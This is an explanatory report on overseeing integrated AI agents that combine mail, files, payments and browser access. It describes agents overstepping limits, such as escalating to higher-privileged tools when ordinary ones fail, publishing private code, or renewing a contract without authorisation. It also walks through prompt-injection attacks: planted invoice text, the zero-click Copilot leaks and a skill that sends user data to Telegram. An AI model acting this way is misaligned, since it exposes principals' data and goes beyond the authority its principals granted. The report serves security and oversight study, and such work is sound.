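# Oversight of AI agents that combine many tasks and broad permissions

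## What changes when separate AI applications become one agent

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model carries out a task by acting in other software. It may search a mailbox, edit a spreadsheet, run a command or fill in a web form, whereas a chatbot only returns text. Until recently, someone who wanted AI help with several kinds of work used separate products, such as a chat assistant for questions, a coding agent for software and perhaps a browser with a built-in assistant. During 2026 the large AI companies began combining these products into *integrated agents*. An integrated agent does work formerly split among separate applications and has access to several of them. It runs on an *agent platform*, the product and infrastructure through which a company operates the agent, connects it to other software and sets its controls. The *provider* is the company that develops the agent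 or its model and puts it on the market, and the *deployer* is the organisation or person that puts it to use.

People oversee such an agent by limiting what it can access, approving or blocking its actions, monitoring what it does, and undoing what went wrong. Most of these methods were developed for separate applications, and combining those applications into one agent changes the conditions under which the methods work.

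### How an agent carries out a task

Suppose the owner of a bakery asks an agent to check whether the flour supplier's latest invoice matches the order, and to write to the supplier if it doesn't. The platform passes this instruction to the model with a list of tools it may use. The model drafts a plan (find the invoice, find the order, compare the two, write to the supplier) and produces a *tool call*, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and gives the details it needs. The first call searches the mail for the supplier's name.

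Ordinary software on the platform reads the model's call and executes it, so the model never accesses the mailbox directly. The software uses a *connector*, a link that lets the agent read from or act in another application. OpenAI packages its connectors as "plugins". The mail service returns the matching messages, and the platform adds them to the model's input text. The model then produces the next call, which opens the order spreadsheet. The cycle repeats until the model writes a final answer instead of another call. Before sending the email, the platform may show the owner an *approval prompt*, a request to allow or refuse the action.

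The mail service has to check that the search is legitimate. When the owner first connected her mailbox, she signed in with the mail service, which then issued the platform a *token*, a digital credential that lets software act in a service without a password. A token works much like a hotel key card. Reception checks the guest's identity once, and after that the door checks only the card. Anyone holding the card can get in, and reception can cancel it without changing the lock. A platform can keep the token away from the model, since the model only writes the calls and other software executes them. Anthropic built its agent Claude Duet this way. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026) says the agent "never directly sees your passwords or sign-in tokens".

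Each token has a *scope*, the set of operations it allows. The hotel card opens only room 412 and the gym, and a mail token might allow reading messages but not sending them. The *principal* is the person or organisation on whose behalf and authority the agent acts. If a man collects a parcel for his neighbour with her signed slip, the neighbour is the principal. At the bakery, the principal is clearly the owner. This is less clear in a large firm, where an employee may type the instruction but the mailbox and the money belong to the firm.

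*Least privilege* is the rule that a program gets only the access it needs for its current task. For the invoice task, that would mean read access to the supplier's messages and one spreadsheet, plus permission to send one reply. Standing access to all the owner's mail, her bank account and her shop's website would break the rule, even if it might be useful the next day.

The invoice can also mislead the agent. Suppose someone has added small print telling AI assistants to forward the past year's invoices to an unfamiliar address. The owner would ignore it, but a model might obey, because it receives both her instruction and the invoice's contents as text. This is *prompt injection*, in which an agent wrongly treats text in the material it reads as an instruction. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (April 2026), which presented shared agents for teams, named prompt injection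 as a hazard and described built-in safeguards against misleading outside content.

### The merger of ChatGPT, Codex and Atlas

OpenAI had been moving ChatGPT from answering towards acting for at least a year before the merger. In July 2025 it gave the assistant its own computer, and *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) suggested requests such as planning and buying the ingredients for a Japanese breakfast for four. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and web browser, Atlas, stayed separate. From March 2026, according to Engadget's *OpenAI releases a new ChatGPT tool for all things work related*, the company worked publicly on a desktop "super app" to combine the three.

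OpenAI released that application on 9 July 2026. Its announcement, *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026), described a desktop program with three parts: Chat for conversation, Codex for software development, and a new agent called ChatGPT Work for long tasks that end in a finished document, spreadsheet or website. OpenAI built Work on Codex technology. People who already had the Codex app received the new ChatGPT app as an ordinary update, while the old ChatGPT app became "ChatGPT Classic". OpenAI moved Atlas's functions into a built-in browser and a Chrome extension, and scheduled Atlas to stop working on 9 August.

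The Decoder's *OpenAI pairs its GPT-5.6 public rollout with ChatGPT Work* describes Work as mostly a rebrand of Codex for office work, noting that scheduled tasks, plugins and computer control already existed in ChatGPT or Codex. That seems a fair judgment of how new the product is, but the rebrand is still a substantial change for oversight. It gives a tool designed for programmers, who can often read the commands it runs, to people who mostly cannot.

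That shift had begun before the merger. OpenAI reported that by July more than 5 million people were using Codex every week and more than 1 million were using it for work outside software development. That is roughly one in five, but both figures are minimums and OpenAI did not say whether the second was also a weekly count. The pool of possible users is far larger. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), from the company's developer conference in late September, gave a total of 1.2 billion weekly users, most of whom may never have started an agent task.

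Work's access depends on where it runs. Through plugins, it connects to mail (Gmail, Outlook), workplace chat (Slack, Microsoft Teams), file stores (Google Drive, SharePoint), calendars, customer databases and project trackers. On the desktop, it can also use local files, with the user's permission, and operate the built-in browser. A function called Computer Use lets it click, type and move files across the machine's applications in the background. Permission scopes restrict the agent less when it operates a browser or desktop applications than when it uses connectors. A mail token can exclude sending, but an agent that operates a website where the user has signed in can in principle do whatever the user could do there, unless the platform adds its own limits.

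The agent can also act when no person is present. Scheduled Tasks run once, repeat at set times or start when something happens in a connected application. In one of OpenAI's examples, the agent turns new Teams and Slack messages into updated documents or slides and then shares important changes with the team. The agent may be acting on an instruction that is weeks old, and the message that triggers it may come from someone other than the principal.

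### What has changed since July

OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) show the product's reach growing steadily. On 20 August OpenAI added a plugin that reads and sends Apple Messages. By default, the user must approve the text and recipients before a message is sent. Five days later OpenAI let subscribers start Work tasks from a new Gmail message, a Slack post or a change to code on GitHub. The same update also let Work's cloud browser act on some websites that require a login, and the session may stay open for later tasks. By mid-September users could connect several accounts to one plugin, which brings personal and work mail into the same conversation.

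The largest addition came on 29 September, when OpenAI launched "dots", agents that keep working between conversations, each on its own cloud computer. A dot can connect to more than 4,000 applications, according to OpenAI's launch notice, *dots のご紹介* (2026). It can fill in logins saved in a password manager if the user permits it, and in the United States it can pay for purchases if the user approves each one, according to Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*. At launch, Enterprise access was in beta and off by default. Nine weeks later it was on by default, and OpenAI extended dots to the $20-a-month Plus plan worldwide, as announced in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*.

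The merged application keeps some of the old partitions. Chat and Work share a list of recent conversations, but Codex has a separate view and history, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex*. Administrators of company accounts can separately allow or block Work in the cloud, Work on the local machine and Codex on the local machine. Work on the web or a phone cannot open files on the user's computer directly.

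### Other companies' platforms

Meta launched its own agent, Muse, on 8 September 2026. *Introducing Muse* (Meta, 2026) describes it as a personal agent that "proactively helps people meet their goals". *Meta launches Muse AI assistant* (Albergotti, 2026) compares it to a computer on Meta's servers that can control a user's email, calendar or health information on command. Each user gets a separate virtual machine, a simulated computer walled off from the others (Constantin, *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates*, 2026). Muse can send emails, book travel and make payments (Revell, *Meta introduces Muse, a personal AI agent that can send emails*, 2026). *Meta wants you to trust its Muse AI with your calendar* (Gangwar, 2026) describes connectors for Gmail, Google Calendar and health services, as well as App Store screenshots from just before the launch that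 showed approval prompts before Muse sends a message or spends money.

Anthropic still lists Claude Code for programming, Cowork for office work and Claude Duet as separate products. Duet, which opened to a waitlist of American subscribers on 21 October, monitors a user's connected applications, sends a morning brief and takes on jobs that range from scheduling meetings to building web apps. The automatic reviewer that approves Duet's actions is the same one that Claude Code uses, and Duet's handling of credentials follows a design that Anthropic made for business customers. A company's applications can therefore come to share the same safeguards even when they remain separate products.

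Google and Microsoft are also moving towards a single agent, by building their assistants, Gemini and Copilot, into the mail, calendar, document and file services they already own. OpenAI and Anthropic have to connect to those services. The platforms also overlap, because an organisation can deploy OpenAI's specialist dots in Agent 365, Microsoft's system for managing agents. Those agents are then subject to both companies' controls.

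### Capability, permissions and control

Merging separate applications into one agent concentrates capability, permissions and control, which are easy to confuse but call for different safeguards. *Capability* is what the agent can do, such as write a program, interpret a contract or operate a website. *Permissions* are which accounts, files and functions it is allowed to access, and with what scope. *Control* is who sets its rules, including the defaults that apply when nobody has chosen otherwise.

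Any one of them can change while the others stay the same. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2* describes bringing a new generation of models to Work and Codex, which changed the agent's capability even for people who had granted it no new access. Someone who connects an iCloud mailbox, which ChatGPT has supported since late October, widens the agent's permissions without making it more capable. And OpenAI could turn dots on by default for Enterprise customers without changing a model or an access token. An administrator who reviews only the list of connected applications will notice the new mailbox but may well miss the other two changes.

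Keeping AI applications separate provides some protection, even when nobody designed the separation as a safeguard. A coding agent with no connection to the mailbox cannot leak mail, and a mail assistant that cannot run programs can do only limited harm with a malicious attachment. An integrated agent combines these abilities and access, so if the deployer wants to restore the old boundaries, someone has to build and maintain them.

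Control becomes concentrated in a less visible way. A company that used five AI products had to manage five vendors' settings, which was tedious and probably left gaps, but no single vendor's decision affected all five products. On one platform, the provider decides which settings exist and what their defaults are, which also gives it market power. The deployer's administrators choose among those settings, and individual users choose among the options the administrators leave open. Shipper (2026), in *Vibe Check*, described OpenAI's aim as making ChatGPT an operating system for work. The comparison fits well here because the maker of an operating system determines which permissions programs can request.

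In September, ChatGPT began applying the user's general plugin setting to new health data connections. That setting defaults to "Allow low-risk actions", which lets ChatGPT use connected health records without asking each time. OpenAI explained that more than 70 percent of Health users had already chosen this arrangement. That is a reasonable basis for the default, but a new user who would rather be asked has to find the setting and change it.

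A single platform also has advantages for the overseer. It has one list of connections to review and revoke, one place to stop a task, and potentially one record of everything the agent did. OpenAI already lets enterprise administrators see Work's conversations and actions through its Compliance API. Five separate products would produce five partial records in different formats, and nobody would be responsible for combining them. Because a merger can weaken some kinds of oversight and help others, it is more useful to assess its effect on each kind than to ask whether it makes oversight easier or harder overall.

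## How combined permissions widen what an agent can do

Suppose the bakery's owner connects five applications to one agent. In her mail, the agent can read messages and contacts, and send email. In the accounts, it can read the ledger and the payroll, and send invoices. In the file drive, it can read recipes and supplier contracts, and share files by link. In the calendar, it can read appointments and the staff rota, and send invitations. On the shop's website, it can read customer details and orders, and publish pages. She has a good reason for each permission, but together they also let the agent publish the payroll on the website.

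### Counting the routes

A route is a pairing of one readable store with one outward channel. An application *i* with rᵢ stores and wᵢ channels has rᵢ × wᵢ routes, so separate applications have Σ(rᵢ × wᵢ) in total. An agent that holds all their permissions can pair any store with any channel, which gives it (Σrᵢ) × (Σwᵢ) routes. The bakery's five applications each have two stores and one channel, so merging them raises the number of routes from 5 × (2 × 1) = 10 to 10 × 5 = 50. All 40 new routes connect one application's store to another application's channel, so an owner who approved the applications one at a time would probably never have considered them.

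The gap widens as applications are added. Ten such applications have 20 routes when separate and 200 when merged. For the same reason, restrictions such as narrower token scopes are more valuable when applications are merged. Removing the website's publishing channel closes two routes if the applications are separate and ten if they are merged into one agent.

This number counts possible routes, not the probability of harm. The route from the payroll to the website matters far more than one from the recipes to a calendar invitation, so an agent with 50 routes isn't necessarily five times as dangerous as one with 10. The count also makes the separate applications look slightly safer than they are, because the owner could always paste payroll figures into an email herself.

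Checking each permission separately misses risks that come from combining them. In *ChainCaps*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that reads a confidential document, summarises it and sends the summary to an outside address. The agent passes the permission check at every tool but still leaks the document's contents, which they call "permission laundering". Their remedy attaches to each piece of data a record of where it may go. As the data passes from tool to tool, destinations can be removed from the record but never added. The remedy covers only data movements that their software can observe. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) describes the same hazard in cloud systems, where a sequence of tool calls can be unsafe even when each call is safe on its own.

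### The confused deputy

Security engineers knew a version of this problem long before language models. *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 article by Hardy, describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Tymshare offered its customers a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. The compiler recorded usage statistics in a file in a system directory, so the engineers let it write to any file there. That directory also held the company's billing records.

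The compiler also let users name a file to receive debugging output, and one user typed the name of the billing file. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

Hardy considered the obvious fixes and found problems with each. If the compiler refused the billing file's name, other sensitive files in the directory would still be exposed. If it refused the whole directory, it might block users who had legitimate access. The code had been correct until the engineers added the permission. From then on, the compiler had authority from both the user who ran it and the engineers who installed it, with no way to indicate which authority it was using for a particular write. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two.

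Hardy favoured using a reference that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. Computer scientists call this a capability, which in this sense has nothing to do with an agent's abilities. A user without a capability for the billing file could not have directed the compiler to it, because typing the file's name would have had no effect.

Most systems still give programs *ambient authority*, which means that a program only has to name a resource and an operation, and the system checks whose program it is but not where the request came from. In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) linked this weakness to access control lists, which record who may use each resource. They observed that in practice these lists identify broad categories such as user accounts and don't distinguish between running programs. A game and a payroll program that the same person starts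 may therefore have the same access.

An agent that reads untrusted text while holding a user's access follows the same pattern. The bakery's agent gets its authority from the owner's tokens, but the addresses and file names it acts on can come from anywhere, including the small print on an invoice. If the model follows instructions in the small print and writes a call to forward a year of invoices to a stranger, the platform attaches the owner's mail token and the mail service receives a valid request. Hiding tokens from the model, as Anthropic does in Claude Duet, protects them from theft but doesn't prevent this misuse, because the model can cause a token to be used without seeing it.

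*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) calls language-model agents "confused deputies by construction", which seems right and may even understate the problem. Tymshare's compiler had separate code for statistics and debugging output, so a programmer could in principle have given each its own authority. A model has no such division and can't reliably tell which words carry the owner's authority. The paper proposes treating every tool visible to the model as temporary authority, and withholding dangerous tools until the task requires them and someone has authorised their use.

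### Three conditions for a data leak

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", named three conditions that are dangerous in combination: the agent has access to private data, it reads content that an attacker could have written, and it can communicate with the outside. Attackers can trick an agent that meets all three into fetching private data and sending it out. The trick won't work every time, because a model's output varies from one run to the next, but attackers can keep rewording the text they plant.

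A mailbox by itself meets all three conditions of what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": it holds private data, anyone can write to it, and it can send messages. Other applications may meet all three only when combined. A payroll program that takes no input from strangers is fairly safe, and so is a browser assistant that isn't signed in to anything, but an agent that operates both can read a malicious web page and then open the payroll. Willison noted that vendors usually fix such flaws by stopping their own product from sending data out, and that they can do nothing about combinations that users assemble themselves.

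Researchers found the three conditions together in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant that can read a worker's email, chats and files. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), a report for the security company Cato Networks, describes three ways to make Copilot leak private data. The attacker only had to send the victim an email. Even if the victim never opened it, Copilot retrieved it while answering an ordinary request and then sent private data to the attacker's server. Microsoft fixed the flaws between 17 September and 15 November 2026, and the researchers knew of no real attack that had used them (AIAIAI.FYI, *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot*, 2026).

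The danger crossed from one application to others. The planted text arrived by mail, while the data within Copilot's reach included chats and files.

In June 2025 Microsoft disclosed EchoLeak, an earlier flaw that let Copilot leak data in a similar way and had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) reported that Microsoft had already fixed it and that there was no evidence of malicious use. Willison (2025) identified the three conditions in that case too.

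These cases don't show how often such leaks happen. Security researchers found all four flaws, and Cato, which reported the three recent ones, has a reason to publicise them because it sells protection for AI systems. Still, Microsoft's repairs confirm that the flaws were real. Copilot needed another three repairs more than a year after EchoLeak, which suggests that blocking one route for leaking data tends to leave others open.

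Willison doubted that products sold to filter out planted instructions could be reliable enough, because an attacker needs only one success and a filter that stops 95% of attacks is therefore a failure in web security. *New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025) summarises some evidence for this view, from a study in which 14 researchers, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most of the defences' developers had originally reported rates near zero. In a competition with 500 participants, human attackers defeated all 12. The study dates from October 2025, and newer defences may do better, but the Copilot repairs of autumn 2026 give little reason to rely on filters alone.

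Willison's test covers only the theft of data, as he acknowledged. An agent can delete data, as one did at the software company PocketOS, without sending anything anywhere. It is also hard to decide what counts as "untrusted content". Any stranger can write to a seemingly internal customer database if customers fill it in through a form on the website. The test is also little help when a task requires all three conditions, as answering email does.

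### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) addresses some of these gaps. It lists three properties:

- **A:** the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change the state of a system or communicate externally.

Within one session, an agent may have at most two of the three properties. A new session starts without the earlier text in the model's context. If a task needs all three properties in the same session, a person or some other reliable check must supervise the agent. Property C includes changing a system as well as sending data out, so the rule also covers deletion and sabotage, an addition Willison welcomed.

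Meta illustrated the rule with an email assistant that a spam message tries to hijack. The developer can remove A by letting the assistant read only mail from trusted senders, or remove B by running it in a test environment without real data. To limit C, the developer can let the assistant send mail only to trusted recipients or have a person check each draft. An agent may also change its properties partway through a session. For example, it could research on the open web, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

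When the rule came out, Meta's diagram marked the pairing of A and C as "safe". Readers immediately objected that an agent acting on a stranger's instructions can do harm even without access to private data, and Meta changed the label to "lower risk". One of the rule's developers explained that B was meant to cover any system that matters, and that the rule sets a minimum and does not guarantee safety.

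A harder problem is that the rule applies to each session separately, but text saved in one session can be read in another. An agent might read a malicious web page on Monday and save notes containing the planted text to a file. On Tuesday, in a new session with access to the accounts, it opens the file. Each session has only two properties if the developer counts the notes as trusted, yet an agent with access to the accounts has now read the planted text. To prevent this, the developer would have to treat everything the agent wrote on Monday as untrusted, which is difficult to keep up when the agent works on the same documents for weeks.

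Meta acknowledged that a user may confirm a warning without reading it, that the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes, and that human approval is poorly suited to background work. These limits matter more for integrated agents, since most of them are useful because they have all three properties. Muse, which Meta launched ten months after publishing the rule, has all three, so it needs supervision under the rule. The approval prompts in its App Store screenshots would provide at least some of that supervision.

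### When several agents share the permissions

A company could try to avoid the problem by dividing the permissions among several agents. Parisel (2026) argues in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* that this isn't enough, because one agent can act through another. Least privilege limits what each agent may access directly. Parisel's "least autonomy" also counts what an agent might bring about through other agents it can influence.

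The model starts with a tree of the company's resources, with the whole company at the root, then divisions, departments and teams, and individual files or queues at the ends. The *blast radius* of two actions measures how far apart their resources lie in this tree:

d(a, b) = F × 1/2^(2D+1)

D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, and F is a multiplier between 1 and 2 that rises with their sensitivity. Two resources that share only the root (D = 0) score F/2, while two in the same third-level team score F/128. Two actions on the same resource score zero.

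One agent can influence another if it can write something the other reads, or if the two can exchange messages. The model records a link when the largest blast radius among the two agents' relevant actions reaches a threshold the company sets. An agent's *effective autonomy* is its own permitted actions plus those of every agent it can reach through one or more links.

A system satisfies least autonomy if no agent's effective autonomy includes two actions further apart than a fixed budget, the company has explicitly allowed every link, and no two agents are in a position to "collude". Parisel defines collusion by how permissions are arranged, regardless of what the agents intend. It exists if one agent can influence another and either of them controls an approval that opens the other's access, or if linked agents can together reach two areas that the company wants to keep apart.

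Parisel gives the example of an invented company with a budget of 0.5. One agent requests a release and can write the evidence for its review. Another reads that evidence and controls the approval. Each has an effective blast radius of about 0.22, which is within the budget, but the model flags the pair because the requesting agent can influence the decision on its own request. Parisel also proves that lowering the threshold for links, or examining a larger group of agents, never removes a collusion finding. This follows quite directly from the definitions, but it is useful because it lets an administrator tighten the screening without losing earlier warnings.

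If the company in the example merges the two agents into one, the permissions stay the same and still fit within the budget. But the test no longer detects collusion, because it compares only distinct agents. The merged agent passes all three requirements even though it controls the approval of its own request. Parisel treats an agent that controls its own access as a problem, but reports it separately from collusion and doesn't include it in the three requirements. A company that runs one integrated agent would need to add that check.

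The model has other limits, most of which Parisel states. It ignores time and the order of actions. A link shows that influence is possible, not that data ever flowed. The model treats reading a file and deleting it as zero distance apart. Its sensitivity labels cover confidentiality and integrity but not financial loss or physical safety. Its results also depend on an accurate map of the company's resources and approvals, which few companies are likely to have. Because the model counts all the permissions of every reachable agent, it will probably raise many false alarms, and Parisel has not yet measured how many.

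### People already hold combined access

A sceptic could reply that people already hold combined permissions. The bakery's owner can read the payroll and publish a web page, so by the count above she has all 50 routes herself. In a larger firm, an office manager may have access to the mail, the accounts and the website. Firms have long managed this with job rules, audits and some trust. If an agent only borrows a person's access, why should the combination be more dangerous when the agent uses it?

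An agent with the same permissions as a person has the same access, but it can act faster. Someone who copies payroll records onto a website by hand has many chances to notice the mistake, while an agent could finish in seconds. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) uses the term "maximum completed effect" for the most consequential thing an agent can do before someone or something else has to make an independent decision. Two workers with identical permissions can differ greatly on this measure.

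OpenAI gives the example of an invoice agent that finds a document-signing subscription about to lapse and tries to renew it so that work can continue. The vendor and the amount may be permitted, but nobody authorised the agent to enter a new contract. An employee would usually recognise the new commitment and ask first, though some would simply renew. Conventional software would stop because its rules don't cover the case. The agent may treat the renewal as part of its job. The example is only an illustration, but it shows that combined permissions can cause trouble without an attacker.

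One provider's model works for a great many principals, so wording that misleads one copy of it has a good chance of misleading others. By contrast, when fraudsters send the same email to millions of people, each recipient judges it separately, and those who have been fooled can warn their colleagues.

The most serious difference between an agent and an office manager is that an outsider can choose the agent's mistakes by planting instructions in text it reads. This matters more than the agent's speed and scale, which make a mistake worse. People fall for fraud too, and a convincing fake invoice might fool a tired clerk more easily than a good model. But no clerk would forward a year of invoices because of small print addressed to AI assistants, and the Copilot attacks worked through messages that the victim had never opened. The comparison with an office manager is therefore reasonable for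 an agent that reads only what its principal has written, but poor for one that works through incoming mail.

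## Limiting what the agent can reach

When a combination of permissions creates a risk, the most direct way to remove that risk is to withhold one of them. Such limits don't depend on the model's judgment during an attack. But someone has to decide how much access a task needs, which is harder than it looks.

### From consent to tool call

When the bakery's owner connects her mailbox, the mail service's sign-in page lists the scopes the platform requests. Many services handle this step through an open standard called OAuth. If she accepts, the platform's token carries those scopes. Days later, when the agent searches for the flour supplier's messages, the platform attaches the token to the call. The mail service checks that the token is valid and that its scopes cover searching, then returns the messages.

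The mail service receives the call and the token but not the owner's instruction, so it can't tell whether she asked the agent to find the flour invoice or her bank statements. A token for reading mail allows both searches.

Her consent also can't be narrower than the list of permissions on the consent page, which the provider writes and she can usually only accept or refuse as a whole. In *MiniScope*, Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) compared the permissions that ChatGPT's and Claude's connectors requested with the actions the connectors offered, and found six connectors that requested too much. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested permissions covering 50 operations when 32 would have been enough. The extra permissions allowed it to change and delete mail, although it offered only reading. A user could not have fixed this by reading the consent page carefully. The comparison dates from late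 2025, so the exact counts are probably out of date.

### Borrowed access and separate identity

An agent can act through *delegated access*, using tokens that a user has granted it, or it can have an identity of its own.

An agent with delegated access can't reach anything its user can't, so if a firm removes a clerk's access to the payroll, her agent loses it too. She can disconnect the agent by cancelling its tokens, and her own login keeps working. But people usually have much broader access than any one task requires. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, give the example of a coding assistant on GitHub, a service where programmers keep code in projects called repositories. With one common type of token, the assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can access. Summarising the open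 issues in one repository requires only two read-only tools.

In one reported case, a malicious instruction in a public repository led an agent to publish its user's private code. An access token that could only read that repository would have prevented this, but the agent would then have been unable to do the user's next job, fixing a failing build.

Microsoft's security guidance recommends a dedicated identity for each agent, with a named human owner, a stated purpose and narrow roles. The administrator can then give the agent less access than any employee has, and can suspend it everywhere at once without locking out any employees. This works only if the agent doesn't share its credentials with other agents, and if suspending the identity also cancels tokens already issued.

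A separate identity creates a risk when several people use the same agent. Suppose a firm's agent can read the payroll because the finance team needs it to. If an apprentice in another department asks the agent for the managers' salaries, the payroll system receives a request from an agent with valid access. The agent has become a confused deputy, even though no attacker is involved. AWS, Amazon's cloud company, lists this among the common mistakes and says that if the platform doesn't pass on the user's identity, "every call runs with the agent's permissions".

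A safer rule is to allow an action only if the agent's role, the user's own access and the current task all permit it:

allowed actions = A(agent) ∩ A(user) ∩ A(task)

In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that the system should check at each tool call whether the right person authorised that specific action, because a valid credential doesn't prove that they did. After reviewing 89 sources, they identify enforcement at each tool call as one of the main unsolved problems. The first two sets in the rule are written down somewhere, but the third usually isn't, and most research on access limits is about how to determine it.

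### Levels of restriction

The coarsest restriction is to hide a tool from the model. The bakery's agent will normally never call the publishing tool if it has no description of it. The platform can also leave a tool visible but block calls to it, for instance until the owner approves. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), an audit of common software frameworks for building agents, reports that they let a developer choose which tools an agent has but by default don't check whether each call is authorized.

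Many tools can be harmless or dangerous depending on the details of the call. An agent may need to email the flour supplier, but it should not email last year's invoices to a stranger who asks for them. A rule that restricts a call's *arguments*, the details that the model fills in, can allow the first email and block the second. In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) compared rules of this kind with a defence that only filtered the list of tools. The filter disrupted the agent's ordinary work more and let more attacks through, because it had to allow or block each tool completely.

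The amount of data a connector returns also matters. The mail connector could return only the supplier's messages, and perhaps only this month's. Whatever the agent reads stays in the model's context after the platform withdraws the permission, so it can still leak, and any instructions planted in it can still mislead the model. Microsoft therefore advises limiting access by data collection and sensitivity label as well as by operation.

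An agent may pass part of a job to a *sub-agent*, a helper agent with its own role. A sub-agent that inherits all of its parent's access will usually have more than it needs. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, a system for coding agents that sets a ceiling on access for the whole task before the agent has read any files or tool output. Sub-agents can receive access only within that ceiling. The delegating agent proposes how much access to hand over, so if planted text misleads it, it could still grant too much, up to the ceiling.

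### Why the smallest permission may not be unique

Least privilege assumes that one of the permissions sufficient for a task is the smallest. Xu (2026) tested this assumption in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, using Google's and Microsoft's published tables of what each permission allows. The tables cover 23,852 Google operations and 22,305 permission-operation pairs in Microsoft Graph, the programming interface to Microsoft 365 and related services.

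A grant F may combine several permissions. Let A(F) be the set of all operations those permissions allow. F is sufficient for a task if A(F) contains every operation the task needs, and F is smaller than a grant G if A(F) is a proper subset of A(G). Two sufficient grants may each allow an operation that the other doesn't. If no grant smaller than either one is sufficient, both are minimal and the task has no smallest sufficient grant.

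An agent that needs to read a project's metadata in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service, can use either of two permissions that are minimal for the task. The *bigquery* permission allows 286 operations across 10 services, and 144 of them change something. The *cloud-platform.read-only* permission allows 565 operations across 27 services, but by Xu's count only 61 of them change anything. Xu judges this mostly from the type of web request, which is presumably why the count for a read-only permission is above zero. Both choices satisfy least privilege, but a company that worries about exposing data across its systems would choose the first, and one that worries about damage would choose the second.

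Xu found no unique smallest grant for 3.2% of Google tasks and for 29.8% to 33.3% of Microsoft Graph tasks, depending on the type of access. These rates describe the permission systems, because the tasks come from how the tables group operations, not from records of what agents do. An office agent might run into this problem more or less often.

Microsoft rates its permissions from 1 to 4, but candidate permissions often have the same rating. For example, an application can use either of the two minimal permissions to list and create records of which applications have access to what. Both are rated 4, although one reaches 355 endpoints and the other reaches 11.

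It is easy to choose the wrong grant even when every option is available. Xu offered six frontier models minimal and larger grants and asked for the one that gave the least additional authority. They chose a minimal grant 99.0% of the time. Yet in 22.1% of decisions, another available grant was at least as good on all four of Xu's risk measures and better on at least one. A test that checks only for minimality would pass those choices. Xu suggests showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant, which seems right, since the decision depends on which risk the organisation would rather take. Google and Microsoft could also remove many of these cases by adding intermediate permissions.

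### How often agents and add-ons take too much

Agents don't always use a narrower option, even when one clearly exists. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, built ToolPrivBench, a test with 544 simulated scenarios. Each offers six tools that can all complete the task, three with ordinary privileges and three with higher ones. In one scenario, the agent has to change an employee's manager. It can use the normal personnel form or write directly to the employee database, which bypasses the usual checks.

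In the test, the ordinary tools first return a temporary fault, such as a connection error. The agent can try again, switch to another ordinary tool or escalate to a more powerful one. It counts as over-privileged if, within five turns, it uses a powerful tool before trying every ordinary one.

Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, but below 10% for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in only 5 scenarios, but did so in 13 after one ordinary tool failed and in 35 after two failed.

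These rates don't measure how often agents overreach in normal use, because the test deliberately makes the ordinary tools fail. The models tested are also several generations old. Still, temporary faults are routine in real software, and people may also look for broader access when their usual access fails.

Add-ons can also lead an agent to do more than its task requires. A *skill* is a package of instructions and sometimes code that teaches an agent a particular job, and anyone can publish one. In *SkillScope*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed 68,312 skills from public marketplaces and confirmed that 6,590 (9.6%) took actions that a user's task didn't authorise or need. One skill for tracking and charting periods of concentrated work also instructed the agent to send the report, along with network settings and the user's command history, to an outside Telegram account.

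To test a suspicious action, SkillScope generates tasks the skill is supposed to handle and runs them with the action removed. If a task still succeeds, the action was unnecessary for that task. The same action can be legitimate for one request and excessive for another, so the 6,590 aren't all malicious. SkillScope then rewrites the skill so that the action runs only when a task needs it. In a test, this reduced excessive actions by 88.56%, and the agents still completed all the legitimate tasks.

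### Telling agents how powerful their tools are

If agents choose powerful tools partly because nothing marks them as such, labels might help. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran all 544 ToolPrivBench scenarios on eight models. They added a note to each tool's description with its type of privilege (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10. In other runs they instructed the model to prefer the least privilege and retry failed tools, or combined the instruction with the labels. As a control, they added irrelevant notes about response times. The results for Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, show the pattern clearly:

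| What the model received | Used a powerful tool before trying every ordinary one | Completed the task without any powerful tool |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 38.4% | 18.8% |
| Response times (control) | 42.5% | 19.5% |
| Privilege labels | 19.1% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 39.5% |
| Labels and instruction | 2.9% | 51.1% |

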